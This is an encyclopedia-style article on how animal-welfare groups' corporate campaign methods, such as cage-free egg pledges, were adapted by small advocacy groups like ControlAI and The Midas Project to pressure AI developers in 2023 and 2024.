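# Advocacy groups that use animal-welfare campaign methods on AI companies

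## How animal-welfare groups learned to change companies

In a corporate campaign, advocates pressure a particular company to adopt a specific policy until it agrees or they give up. Animal-welfare groups in the United States and Europe refined this method during the 2000s and 2010s, mostly by pressing caterers, restaurant chains and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Since 2023, a few small advocacy groups have tried it on AI companies. The best known is The Midas Project, which started in early 2024. Its founder previously campaigned for The Humane League, an American charity central to the egg campaigns.

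The ask is the change that campaigners demand. The target is the company they name, which can end the campaign by accepting the ask. A concession is any change that meets the ask in whole or in part, whether or not the company credits the campaign for it. Egg campaigners wanted a concession called a cage-free pledge, a food company's public promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date.

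### How a campaign runs

The groups kept the ask narrow. In a battery cage, the usual housing for laying hens in most of the world, a bird has no more room than an iPad takes up and stays for about a year and a half, according to Bond (2018), in *How Corporate Reform is Changing the Landscape for Animals*. In a cage-free barn the hens can walk about, perch and lay in nest boxes, though they may never go outdoors. Most of the large American farm-animal groups agreed to press this one issue together; until then, companies had heard different requests from different groups. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* lists that agreement among the reasons for the campaigns' success. (Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker and not a neutral judge here, since it had put $3 million into four of the groups.)

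Campaigners later asked companies to make several changes for chickens raised for meat: different breeds, more space, better lighting and another method of slaughter. Progress has been slower than on eggs. By 2024 campaigners had won over 600 of these pledges, compared with more than 2,500 for eggs, according to Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions*. The number of changes may be only part of the reason, because egg campaigners could also build on labels and a supply of cage-free eggs that already existed.

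Once The Humane League had decided what policy to ask for, it emailed many companies at once. David Coman-Hidy of the charity described the routine in a 2014 interview with Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that assesses animal charities for donors. The emails named competitors that had already adopted the policy and asked about the recipient's plans. Companies often didn't reply, which was useful because the charity could later tell the public that it had tried several times in private. It then picked a few targets that bought a lot of eggs and looked vulnerable, typically because their rivals had already adopted the policy. It ran about two campaigns at a time.

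The next step was a private meeting with the company. In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League met executives of Carrefour, one of the two largest retailers in France. He represented the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups that The Humane League had founded that year. Ross told them that if Carrefour refused, protesters in chicken costumes would turn up at its headquarters and shops, and advertisements would tie the brand to animal cruelty. The two sides could not agree on a deadline, but after a few more months of talks Carrefour promised to go fully cage-free in France. Open Philanthropy reports that the coalition won the overwhelming majority of its pledges by negotiation, including a few in Turkey that took little more than an exchange of emails. The threat still mattered, and in the United States many companies gave way once they had seen the campaign plan.

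When a company refused or would not meet, campaigners put it under increasing public pressure. The Humane League would start a petition on Change.org, which notified the company of each new signature. It then put up a website with a video linking the brand to caged hens, sent it to the company's managers and staff, and later approached reporters, investors and business partners. Volunteers handed out leaflets at the company's outlets. Coman-Hidy thought the leaflets had little direct effect but annoyed companies enough to hurry a settlement. Against the most stubborn companies, campaigners used newspaper and television advertisements, shareholder resolutions, and letters from Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling. In Britain, they stood day after day outside the offices of Noble Foods, the country's largest egg producer, calling the building the headquarters of cruelty. Bond explained that a finance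 manager who had never thought much about hens would have to walk past the protesters and would start to feel bad.

The Humane League's protests were small. In *THL's David and Goliath Story*, a former volunteer estimated that the charity had 100 to 200 active volunteers in the whole country, with half a dozen to a dozen people at most protests. The national figure is a rough one, reached by multiplying the turnout at one protest by the number of cities. If it is close to right, executives were responding to the risk to their brand rather than to the size of the protests. Coman-Hidy similarly said that companies changed when The Humane League convinced them that it was in their economic interest. Tyler Johnston, who later founded The Midas Project, turned this point into a rule about when companies give in.

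Once a company signed, campaigners changed their tone. They announced the pledge and praised the company, sometimes with advertisements in trade papers such as *Supermarket News*, where competitors would see them. As recently as February 2026, the Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs more than 4,900 travel shops, for switching to cage-free eggs in every country where it operates.

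The campaigners then went to the competitors, and the other big French retailers followed Carrefour within months. In September 2015, McDonald's pledged to go cage-free in the United States and Canada within ten years, and Taco Bell and Wendy's followed. *Tactics In Practice*, by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, uses the term "superlinear returns" for this effect, in which a few firms set off a change across an industry.

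### Why the small targets came first

The Humane League began in 2005 with protests against foie gras outside local restaurants in Philadelphia. It worked its way up "restaurant by restaurant, and campus by campus", according to Animal Defense Partnership's *The Humane League*. By 2008 students had persuaded the University of Pennsylvania and 21 Catholic schools to give up eggs from caged hens.

The campus campaigns escalated in steps. Organisers first met the dining managers, and about one university in twenty switched immediately. At the others, they collected student signatures, then went to the student newspaper and the student government. Roughly half to three-quarters of universities switched after a supportive vote. If a university still refused, organisers appealed to alumni donors. Coman-Hidy told Animal Charity Evaluators that every university gave in at that point.

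These wins helped later campaigns. Aramark and Sodexo, two of the largest catering companies in America, earned much of their money from university dining halls, so by the time The Humane League approached their head offices, it had in effect already won at many of the sites they ran. The Humane League's *20 years, for the animals* dates the first commitments from both companies to 2010, while Open Philanthropy treats the pledges they made in early 2015 as the first major ones of the national campaign. Small concessions also made later ones easier. When Burger King and the pancake chain IHOP agreed to buy 2 to 5% of their eggs cage-free, their suppliers had to build some cage-free capacity, which they could then expand. The students who ran campus campaigns also learned how to campaign, and several went on to work at The Humane League.

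The national campaigns followed the same logic, moving from caterers to fast-food chains, then to food manufacturers and finally to supermarkets, and in each sector the first pledge was the hardest to get.

People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) started with a very large company, McDonald's, in a campaign that ended in 2000. According to PETA's *2000*, winning some basic welfare improvements took 11 months and more than 400 demonstrations in over 23 countries. The Humane League's campaigns in 2014, which followed earlier wins, lasted a few months at most. The charity had not yet lost a campaign, partly because it chose companies that already looked likely to give in.

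In India, many small producers sell eggs through informal markets. Open Philanthropy describes such industries as hard to campaign against because no single win is large. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* draws on wider evidence and takes a similar view. It suggests that corporate campaigns probably work better where a few large retailers dominate and compete on reputation, where the public already cares, and where outsiders can easily check whether a company has done what campaigners asked.

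### Cooperative and confrontational groups

Some groups worked closely with companies instead of threatening them. *Corporate campaigns work* (Harris, 2023) describes these groups, such as Compassion in World Farming, as "good cops" and groups such as The Humane League as "bad cops". The good cops held training sessions, some lasting days, for the people who buy food for large companies. They also built relationships with sympathetic managers over years and filed shareholder proposals solely to thank companies for what they had done so far.

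The two sides coordinated because executives found it hard to tell one animal group from another, so an attack by one could wreck another's negotiation. The Humane League asked larger groups which companies they were talking to and stayed away from any that were already drafting a policy with someone else. It targeted companies that had turned the gentler groups down. At Carrefour, a single French group, L214, filled both roles. It already had a relationship with the company, and its presence in the talks was also a sign that the coalition could mount a serious campaign in France.

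Coman-Hidy, speaking for the confrontational side, doubted that cooperation would last without pressure. He described an animal group that gave a grocery chain a big award for a commitment, then took the award back when the chain abandoned the commitment a few years later. The contributions of cooperative and confrontational groups are hard to separate because the same company often heard from both.

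The bad cops used confrontational tactics to press moderate demands. Ross came from a radical wing of the movement, whose members broke windows and raided farms. In *Aaron Ross on how to stay motivated and keep fighting for animals*, an episode of the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp, he said the breakthrough was combining that wing's pressure tactics with modest welfare demands. The pressure worried companies, and the public could sympathise with a request for slightly better conditions.

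### Checking who kept their word

A company that pledges a change ten years away has to do very little at first. The Humane League launched its first campaigns to enforce old pledges in 2019, and such campaigns depend on records. The Open Wing Alliance keeps a public database of pledges called Chicken Watch. Compassion in World Farming runs another tracker, EggTrack. Its *EggTrack 2023 celebrates continued cage-free progress* (2024) urges companies to publish a plan for the switch to cage-free eggs and report on it every year.

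The work is mostly record-keeping. Staff record what each company promised and by when, look for its progress reports, and sort companies into three groups: those that have kept the pledge, those that are behind but still reporting, and those that are not reporting publicly. Where Food Comes From's *New Data Shows 89% Of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* summarises the 2024 count, in which 89% of companies with deadlines up to 2023 had kept their pledges, 2% were behind but reporting, and 7% were not reporting publicly. Counting the last group separately matters because saying nothing is the easiest way to abandon a pledge.

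Campaigners then publish the companies' names. The coalition's yearly ranking of companies with worldwide pledges divides them into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs", according to The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025). For the American market, The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) promises separate reports on caterers, packaged-food brands and restaurants. A dated record also helps when a company changes its mind without announcing it. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* accuses six global brands of abandoning their pledges and reports that some of them removed the deadlines from their websites. AI campaigners adopted this part of the method almost unchanged in the 2025 Seoul Tracker.

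### The record in numbers

In 2023 Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, wrote that advocates had won about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Almost 1,000 companies had kept their promises to go cage-free, which was 88% of those with deadlines by the end of 2022. Harris quotes both figures. The Humane League put the share at 89% for the 2022 deadline.

The latest overall rate is slightly higher, at 92% of pledges due by the end of 2024. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) gives that figure as of July 2025, when more than 2,750 companies had made cage-free egg pledges. Rates for older pledges also rise as companies comply late. According to a reply under *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*, the rate for that group had reached 93% by the following year.

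There are reasons to be cautious about these percentages. The people who compile them also campaigned for the commitments. The 2024 edition covered 1,342 policies, while Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* gives 1,147 companies for the 2025 edition, even though another year of deadlines had passed. Either the list shrank or the two numbers count different things. The rate also gives a small café chain the same weight as a supermarket giant. A commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) suggested weighting each company by the number of hens that supply its eggs, because 92% of companies may not mean 92% of hens.

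According to figures Bond presented, cage-free hens made up 4.4% of the US flock in 2010 and 15.6% in 2017. Their share reached 45.7% by August 2025, still well short of what companies had promised. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges made in 2015 and 2016 would, if kept, cover about 70% of the non-organic flock.

Nearly 40% of companies with pledges had set a 2025 deadline, and the results have been uneven. Most American food manufacturers with pledges followed through, but others removed their policies or stopped reporting, according to The Humane League (2026). The supermarket chain Kroger, whose 2016 pledge was among the campaigns' biggest wins, missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

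Companies' progress on their pledges differs most by region. In November 2026 advocates named ten multinationals that had promised cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed meeting the promise in Asia. *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), the advocates' press release, draws on the companies' own reports. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels complied with its pledge, compared with 0% in Greater China. Unilever had reached 100% in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania, on its latest figure, and said it would end its worldwide commitment. Fifteen months earlier, a report by the Open Wing Alliance had singled Unilever out for praise. The ten also include Aramark, Sodexo and the Mexican bakery company Grupo Bimbo, all early successes for the campaigns. Cage-free eggs are scarcer in much of Asia, so some of these companies may have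 found the promise harder to keep than they expected. Even so, these pledges are weaker than they sound if companies can withdraw them after the deadline.

### How much credit the campaigns deserve

Any estimate of a campaign's value for money depends on attribution, the judgement of whether the change would have happened without the campaign. The researcher Saulius Šimčikas estimated that corporate campaigns between 2015 and 2018 would improve between 9 and 120 years of chicken life for every dollar spent. A "year of chicken life" is one bird living for one year in better conditions, and the estimate does not measure how much better. The range is wide, but even the low end implies a cost of about 11 cents per year of chicken life.

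The main weakness in crediting the campaigns is that laws were also pushing companies away from cages. California's restrictions on cages took effect in January 2015, just as the wave of pledges began, and covered eggs sold in the state as well as eggs laid there. Ten American states now have cage-free laws, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage in 2012. Some companies would have had to change part of their supply anyway, and their pledges may only have announced those changes. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that much or all of the success of its own grants may have been inevitable after the first pledges, but it remains confident that the pledges would not have happened without the advocates.

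The campaigns very probably caused many of the pledges. The cage-free share of American hens had barely moved before the campaigns and climbed steeply after them. Stronger evidence comes from an opponent, Chad Gregory, the president of the trade association United Egg Producers. He said of the change, "They're the ones that are driving this", and complained of chaos and a loss of control. Bond quoted him with some satisfaction. It is much less certain how many hens are now out of cages because of a pledge rather than a law.

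### From eggs to AI models

AI campaigns mostly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These campaigns often involve two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. The framework is roughly equivalent to the cage-free pledge, and the system card to the yearly progress report. The comparison is loose because a visitor to a farm can see whether the hens are in cages, but there is no equally clear way to tell whether a developer has tested a model well enough.

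## The proposal to copy the method, and the first advertisements, 2023

In August 2023 Jamie Harris, who had studied the history of several protest movements, posted a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many animal advocates and AI safety researchers read. It argued that people who wanted safer AI should copy the egg campaigns. AI safety already had research groups such as GovAI, whose experts advised on policy, and a few new protest groups such as PauseAI, but no group with paid staff dedicated to pressing particular companies to change.

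Harris wanted a charity with permanent, full-time employees that would pressure companies. It might appeal to the public, but only to recruit activists or increase the pressure on a company it had already chosen. It could start with friendly meetings, as long as it was willing to take up the company's time, damage its reputation and reduce its profit somewhat if the meetings failed.

Harris had found similar tactics outside animal welfare. Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs, and pressure campaigns probably got Starbucks and other chains to join Fair Trade schemes sooner. Harris attached many caveats to these cases and drew only the general conclusion that pressure can change what companies do.

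Harris also advised AI groups to start small campaigns early and learn from them. The Fish Welfare Initiative, an animal charity, had spent about a year trying to choose its countries and demands mostly through desk research, and later thought that visiting farms would have halved the time. AI safety had money but few experienced campaigners, so Harris suggested that AI groups pay animal charities, which were short of money, to lend them staff.

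### When a company gives in

Tyler Johnston replied to Harris within hours. He had recently left his work on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, without any such deal, to explore the same idea. He liked the proposal but doubted that the method would work on AI companies.

Johnston's doubt came from a rule of thumb about why food companies had given in to campaigns. He thought a company gives in when it expects resisting to harm it at least as much as complying would. Resisting can bring bad publicity, unhappy employees, strained relations with business partners and the risk of harsher regulation. The harm from complying is mostly the cost of the change itself, though executives may also worry that other activists will see them as an easy target. Johnston called the rule an oversimplification based on his own experience rather than statistics, but he still believed it explained most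 of the difference between companies that gave in and those that held out.

An invented example illustrates the rule. Suppose a fast-food chain spends $20 million a year on eggs, and cage-free eggs cost 15% more, so agreeing to switch would cost it $3 million a year. Its executives see a one-in-four chance that the campaign will catch on and wipe out $16 million of the year's profit. The chain agrees because the expected cost of holding out, $4 million, is higher than the cost of switching. If the campaign had looked half as dangerous, the expected cost would have been $2 million, and the chain would have held out.

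The chain also knows roughly the most it could pay, because it is changing only one ingredient. Johnston thought an AI company's costs might have no such limit. He pointed to Google, which had more than 90% of the web search market and was still alarmed by rival chatbots. If a company was that afraid of falling slightly behind, it might refuse any safeguard that slowed it down. He suspected that fossil fuel companies had similarly ignored years of bad publicity because selling more oil was worth far more to them than a better reputation.

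Suppose the same campaigners ask an AI developer to hold back its next model for three months while outsiders test it. The developer values its lead over its rivals at $10 billion and thinks the delay would add 5 percentage points to the risk of losing it. Agreeing would cost $500 million, which is 125 times the $4 million loss the campaign can inflict. If the lead is worth $100 billion, agreeing would cost $5 billion, and the campaign looks even less likely to succeed.

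### Why a race raises both costs

Harris answered that campaigners could use the race to put pressure on companies, because anything that might slow a company by a few months is a powerful threat if it is terrified of losing that time. On 5 September Johnston wrote that he was now much less certain of his original view. He said it seemed obvious, now that Harris had pointed it out, that a company could lose more from a damaged reputation or any other setback when the prize was larger.

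The example shows why this was only a partial change of mind. Suppose that holding out against the campaign would distract managers and put off recruits, adding 1 percentage point to the risk of losing the lead. With a $10 billion lead, that would add $100 million to the original $4 million cost of the campaign. The total would be 26 times the original cost, but still only about a fifth of the cost of the delay. With a $100 billion lead, both costs would be about ten times as large, so the ratio between them would hardly change.

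In the general case, let *V* be the value of the company's lead, *p* the extra risk of losing it if the company accepts the ask, and *q* the extra risk if it withstands the campaign. When *V* is large enough to outweigh all other costs, the company gives in if *qV* ≥ *pV*, or *q* ≥ *p*. *V* cancels out, so high stakes neither help a campaign nor doom it, as Johnston had first feared they would. The campaign has to threaten the company's lead at least as much as the ask does, which is a lot to expect of a small charity that wants a three-month delay.

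A request to publish a document is much easier to win. If writing up a safety policy costs $1 million in staff time and has no effect on the lead, the original $4 million campaign is enough by itself.

| Invented case | Cost of agreeing | Expected cost of holding out | What the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food chain, cage-free eggs | $3 million | $4 million | Agrees |
| AI developer, three-month delay, lead worth $10 billion | $500 million | $104 million | Refuses |
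| AI developer, three-month delay, lead worth $100 billion | $5 billion | About $1 billion | Refuses |
| AI developer, publishing a safety policy | $1 million | At least $4 million | Agrees |

The rule predicts that AI companies will concede policies, test reports and other disclosures well before anything that slows them down. But publishing a document costs little only if its contents are harmless to the company. If the document helped a rival and added a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of losing a $10 billion lead, the expected cost would rise to $11 million, and a $4 million campaign would fail. The company would therefore have good reason to publish the vaguest document that would satisfy the campaigners.

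Crediting a campaign with a concession is also harder when the concession costs the company little, because the company might have made it anyway. Small campaigns are most likely to win concessions of this kind. Johnston remarked in a footnote that if meaningful safeguards cost little, friendly persuasion would hopefully be enough to get them.

The same rule applies to the choice of target. In research on the American anti-abortion movement, Harris had found signs that boycotting everything a company sells disrupts supply more than boycotting one type of product across all companies. Microsoft might therefore be easier to hurt over the chatbot in its Bing search engine than OpenAI over ChatGPT, because Microsoft has many other products to boycott. Harris also suggested starting with companies that were behind on safety and perhaps not at the frontier. That might spread good habits faster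 and make the leading companies less afraid of being overtaken by careless rivals.

Greg Colbourn, who had started a British petition for a halt to AI development, thought the comparison with animal welfare overlooked executives' self-interest. Food executives lose nothing personally when hens stay in cages, whereas AI executives and their families would die along with everyone else if AI caused human extinction. Colbourn argued that AI executives should therefore be easier to persuade to stop, since they need only care about their own lives. But a company that stops alone gives up its lead while its rivals carry on, so its executives are hardly any safer. Colbourn did not expect companies to stop without regulation and international treaties.

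### Nothing precise to ask for

Johnston's second worry was that campaigners could not yet tell an AI company exactly what to do, as egg campaigners could with food companies. In 2023, someone who wanted an AI company to accept outside audits could not say what the audits would consist of, who would carry them out or which models they would cover. The policy specialists Johnston had spoken to were still working on these questions.

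Johnston wrote that food businesses were happy to declare that they cared about animal welfare but much more reluctant to promise to meet United Egg Producers' cage-free guidelines, because a specific promise exposes a company to liability. He feared that campaigners would get mostly vague promises from AI companies, and he included the commitments that several of them had recently made with the White House. Ben Stevenson, an animal-welfare researcher who had also joined AI protests, similarly warned against demands that a company could meet on paper without becoming any safer.

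Johnston took his solution from the campaigns for chickens raised for meat. Campaigners wanted slower-growing breeds but didn't know which were best. They got companies to promise to use, by 2024, whatever breeds the certifier Global Animal Partnership approved after finishing its research with the University of Guelph. An AI developer could likewise promise to test every new frontier model in ways that a trusted certifier approved, and to publish the results, while researchers were still designing the tests.

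Harris asked whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) or Apollo Research could do this, since both already designed tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models. Johnston thought the two organisations were more like Cooks Venture, a company that develops slower-growing chickens. A food company would not promise to buy one breeder's birds permanently, and campaigners would not want it to, because the breeder's standards might slip. He had in mind a charity or government committee with few conflicts of interest, which would approve good tests whoever had designed them. He said he didn't know the field well enough to say how useful this would be.

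The idea might have made campaigners' demands more specific, but it would not have made them cheap to meet. A company that signs up to a standard that has not been written does not know what it will cost, and may back out when it finds out. The precedent is not very encouraging either, since chicken-meat campaigners have won far fewer pledges than egg campaigners.

Harris saw the lack of detail as a danger for campaigners to watch for, while Johnston thought it also made campaigns less promising. Johnston compared it to the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows early on which safeguards a technology needs, and by the time people find out, the technology is hard to change. He asked Harris why campaigns would be just as promising without detailed demands, and the exchange ended there.

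### Petitions, billboards and very little money

By then, a tiny group called the Campaign for AI Safety was already buying advertisements. Nik Samoylov had founded it to call for a moratorium on developing more capable AI. In an early newsletter, the group reported funds of $2,073.24 and a test advertisement on two radio stations in Cairns, Australia. Samoylov had noticed that the advertisement needed to mention AI several times because some listeners would tune in halfway through.

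The group did some of the message testing that Harris later recommended. It tested billboards in surveys and compared names for the technology it feared. According to the Campaign for AI Safety, "killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" worried people more than "godlike AI" but got less agreement, while "superintelligent AI species" worried them less but got more agreement. No similar phrase did better than "godlike AI" on both measures. The group also put up billboards in San Francisco, ran a competition for students to draft a moratorium treaty, and answered government consultations in several countries.

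The Campaign for AI Safety never had the money for much publicity. It told its supporters that it had 37.33 Australian dollars in the bank at the end of June 2023 (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). Samoylov's own petition reached the Australian parliament on 31 July, and the minister for industry and science then had 90 days to respond. Colbourn's petition to the British parliament, which the group promoted, had 38 signatures at that point. Harris was startled by the number and found that two petitions from The Humane League's British branch had drawn 374,791 and 19,826 signatures. Colbourn's petition closed after six months with 145 signatures, well short of the 10,000 it needed to get a reply from the government, according to UK Parliament's *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*.

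Some sympathisers were uneasy about the publicity. When a supporter of the group declared that the debate over whether to do mass outreach was over, another reader called the remark hostile and warned that clumsy advocacy could harm later efforts. Someone who agreed with the supporter replied that only a few months were left to get a pause in place. The group's audience was so small that it probably did little of the harm the cautious reader feared or the good its supporters hoped for.

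The group made its demands of governments, so no company could have ended the pressure by making a concession, and none of this was a corporate campaign. The closest thing to one was a protest that the activist Holly Elmore led outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023, though it was a single event rather than sustained pressure. The protest targeted Meta specifically for releasing the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained system), which let anyone copy and run them.

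Johnston noticed that the new protest groups made a radical demand, a halt to all large training runs, but that their protests were less confrontational than many of The Humane League's. The egg campaigners had combined modest demands with confrontational tactics. Johnston saw room for much more confrontational tactics on AI, though he did not say whether anyone should use them. Stevenson thought they would not help while companies and governments were saying that they intended to regulate AI. Harris was less sure, since people often fail to act on their intentions and a group playing the "bad cop" might pressure them to follow through.

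### ControlAI and the scaling policies

That October, a new group called ControlAI began a louder campaign to stop the first international summit on AI safety from endorsing responsible scaling policies (RSPs), an early kind of safety framework. The British government was due to host the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger's defence of the idea, describes policies in which AI companies promise to stop building larger models once their models reach certain dangerous abilities, and to resume only when they have met set targets for safety and security. Anthropic had published such a policy in September, before its main rivals.

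ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* said the policies would let companies keep making their models more powerful "without limits or guardrails", even though the companies themselves admitted a 10–25% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. That range seems to come from a podcast in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke loosely and gave no time frame, so attributing it to every major company is a stretch.

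The advertisements used statements by people in the AI industry about its dangers. A hired truck drove around Parliament Square in London playing a clip of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us". Another clip showed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked on the methods behind ChatGPT, putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. The back of the truck carried an attack on responsible scaling. Christiano ran ARC, which had promoted responsible scaling policies, and one of his employees complained that the video was an attack on him and that the people behind it were anonymous. Others thought it quoted him fairly. ControlAI's website later named its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at the London AI company Conjecture.

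ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll. The Campaign for AI Safety, which was running a few London billboards of its own, reported that 74% of Britons polled thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities and 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

ControlAI says that it put AI on the front pages in Britain, reversed an endorsement of scaling policies and kept such an endorsement out of the summit's final statement. It also lists among its achievements a speech in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, recognised extinction from AI as a major risk.

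The last of these is the weakest. Sunak had been talking about the danger for months before ControlAI existed. The Campaign for AI Safety had celebrated his promise to look into it around the start of June, and Colbourn's petition opened by welcoming the prime minister's "recent recognition" of the risk.

The claim about the summit statement is harder to judge. On 19 October Fortune (2023) reported that Sunak's government was close to a final text. The draft called for more openness from AI companies, "clear evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing. Any scaling policy needs tests like these, so the draft gives little sign that ControlAI had persuaded the government. If an endorsement of responsible scaling had been removed from an earlier draft, that would be good evidence for ControlAI's claim, but ControlAI doesn't cite such a draft. It does report that Sunak refused to use the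 term "responsible scaling" when asked about it directly. The campaign may have made the phrase awkward, or he may only have been cautious.

Like the egg campaigns, the campaign had a narrow demand and a deadline, but it directed the demand at governments. There was no pledge that an AI company could sign to stop the advertisements.

### Whether to punish a half-measure

In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston argued that the advertisements punished companies for talking openly about the danger and for publishing safety policies, even inadequate ones. He thought campaigners should want more of both, since open talk encourages the public and lawmakers to take the danger seriously. Executives who see their warnings displayed on the side of a truck may stop giving them, and a company that is attacked more for a weak policy than for having none may decide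 not to publish one. The advertisements could also shift public anger from companies that kept quiet about the danger to those that admitted it.

Animal campaigners had handled this differently. When the fried-chicken chain Popeyes promised better conditions for its chickens, the charity Mercy For Animals publicly praised it. Johnston doubted that whoever wrote the press release thought Popeyes had done enough. But the praise showed the company and its competitors that whoever moved first would get some relief from campaigning.

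His decision rule leads to the same conclusion. The rule assumes that a campaign stops when the company gives in. In the invented example, publishing a safety policy costs the developer $1 million and saves it from a $4 million campaign. If campaigners attack the published policy just as hard as they attacked the lack of one, the developer spends the $1 million without avoiding the cost of the campaign.

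One reader thought that Johnston had misread the purpose of the advertisements. The reader argued that if the head of a company believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade or two, the public ought to know and may fairly ask why he is building the technology at all. Johnston agreed that the public should know, but objected that the campaign used the quotations to damage a particular company over a particular safety policy.

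The people behind ControlAI, who included Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, doubted that the companies were being candid. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) accused much of the AI safety community of hiding a belief that AI development should stop. Leahy and Alfour had been urging politicians and investors to stop it, and had often been told that theirs was a minority view and that there was an acceptable way to continue. In their experience, scaling policies were the latest reason people gave for refusing. Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

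A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post set out the evidence for this view without fully sharing it. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, a senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but then asked about jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. When pressed about his worst fear, he said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" but did not mention extinction. Amodei also left his own estimate of the risk out of his Senate testimony. The commenter could also see why people distrusted a policy that let Anthropic, which Amazon had just promised $4 billion, decide for itself when its models had become dangerous.

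Two weeks after the hearing, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The leaders spoke more freely in some places than in others, which is a fair argument for repeating their words to a wider audience. However, it doesn't address Johnston's point about attacking companies for publishing safety policies.

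The charge of lying drew objections. One critic argued that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without being dishonest. In a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Christiano wrote that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer. He found the post "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial". An animal advocate wrote that no other social movement would have got far if it had refused to compromise.

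Another of Johnston's readers defended the pressure itself, arguing that radical activists in the animal and climate movements had made moderate demands look reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. The reader suggested that one group could attack AI executives while another praised them. The reader also thought the executives were unlikely to go quiet, because others would then take over the public debate.

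Johnston agreed that radical groups can help moderate ones, but he distinguished radicalism about an issue from attacks on a specific improvement. Some animal activists had called cage-free eggs a scam, which in his experience only strengthened the belief that the change was meaningless, although evidence showed that it cut the hours hens spent suffering by nearly half. The reader was persuaded and retracted the earlier comment.

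Johnston had the better argument about companies, though he based it on his experience with eggs, and neither side had evidence of how AI executives react to this kind of pressure. His argument is much weaker against ControlAI's aims. A cage-free barn is better than a cage even for someone who wants to end egg farming, but Leahy and Alfour thought that a scaling policy was worse than nothing, because it gave politicians a reason not to stop AI development. If they were right, scaring companies away from such policies would have been a success. The dispute therefore depended on whether the policies would ever make a company stop, and in 2023 none had yet been tested in that way.

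ControlAI's next campaigns also concerned government policy. Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI Past Campaigns*, a saved copy of the group's campaign list, shows that it moved on to exemptions in the European Union's AI Act and then to deepfakes. The work Harris had described was therefore still undone at the end of 2023. Johnston took it on a few weeks later, when he started The Midas Project.

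## The Midas Project and its campaign against Cognition, 2024

Johnston announced The Midas Project on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 June 2024, a few months after founding it. The post also announced the group's first major campaign, against Cognition, a startup that made an AI agent for writing software. Johnston believed nobody had yet used this kind of activism to demand serious self-regulation from an AI company.

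The Midas Project is named after the king in Greek myth who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. The group's *Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable* credits several experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with comparing the myth to AI. They worry that a powerful system will pursue a carelessly chosen goal as literally as the king's wish was granted.

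### One employee and a small budget

The group began as Johnston and some volunteers. He had worked at The Humane League and at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. In a funding appeal in late 2024, The Midas Project reported that he was its only full-time employee and that its work since the summer had cost less than $25,000. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. It had also just become a tax-exempt charity, a status most large American donors require.

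The Midas Project's biggest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Johnston had asked for $150,000. The fund expected to give away $19.86 million in that round, so the group's share was under 0.2%. According to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), its advisers would have allocated the group nothing from an extra $5 million in Tallinn's budget and $40,000 from an extra $10 million. They evidently thought the group worth some support, but less urgent than many others.

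The group does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which lists most of the following year's grants. The list includes $516,000 for Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws, so the fund still supported advocacy. It is unclear whether Johnston applied again.

Johnston said the Midas Project was short of money because some institutions found its work too adversarial and feared lawsuits or damage to their reputations. Open Philanthropy had backed the egg campaigners, but the Midas Project relied mainly on individual donors. It does not accept money from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders, which rules out some of the richest people in the field.

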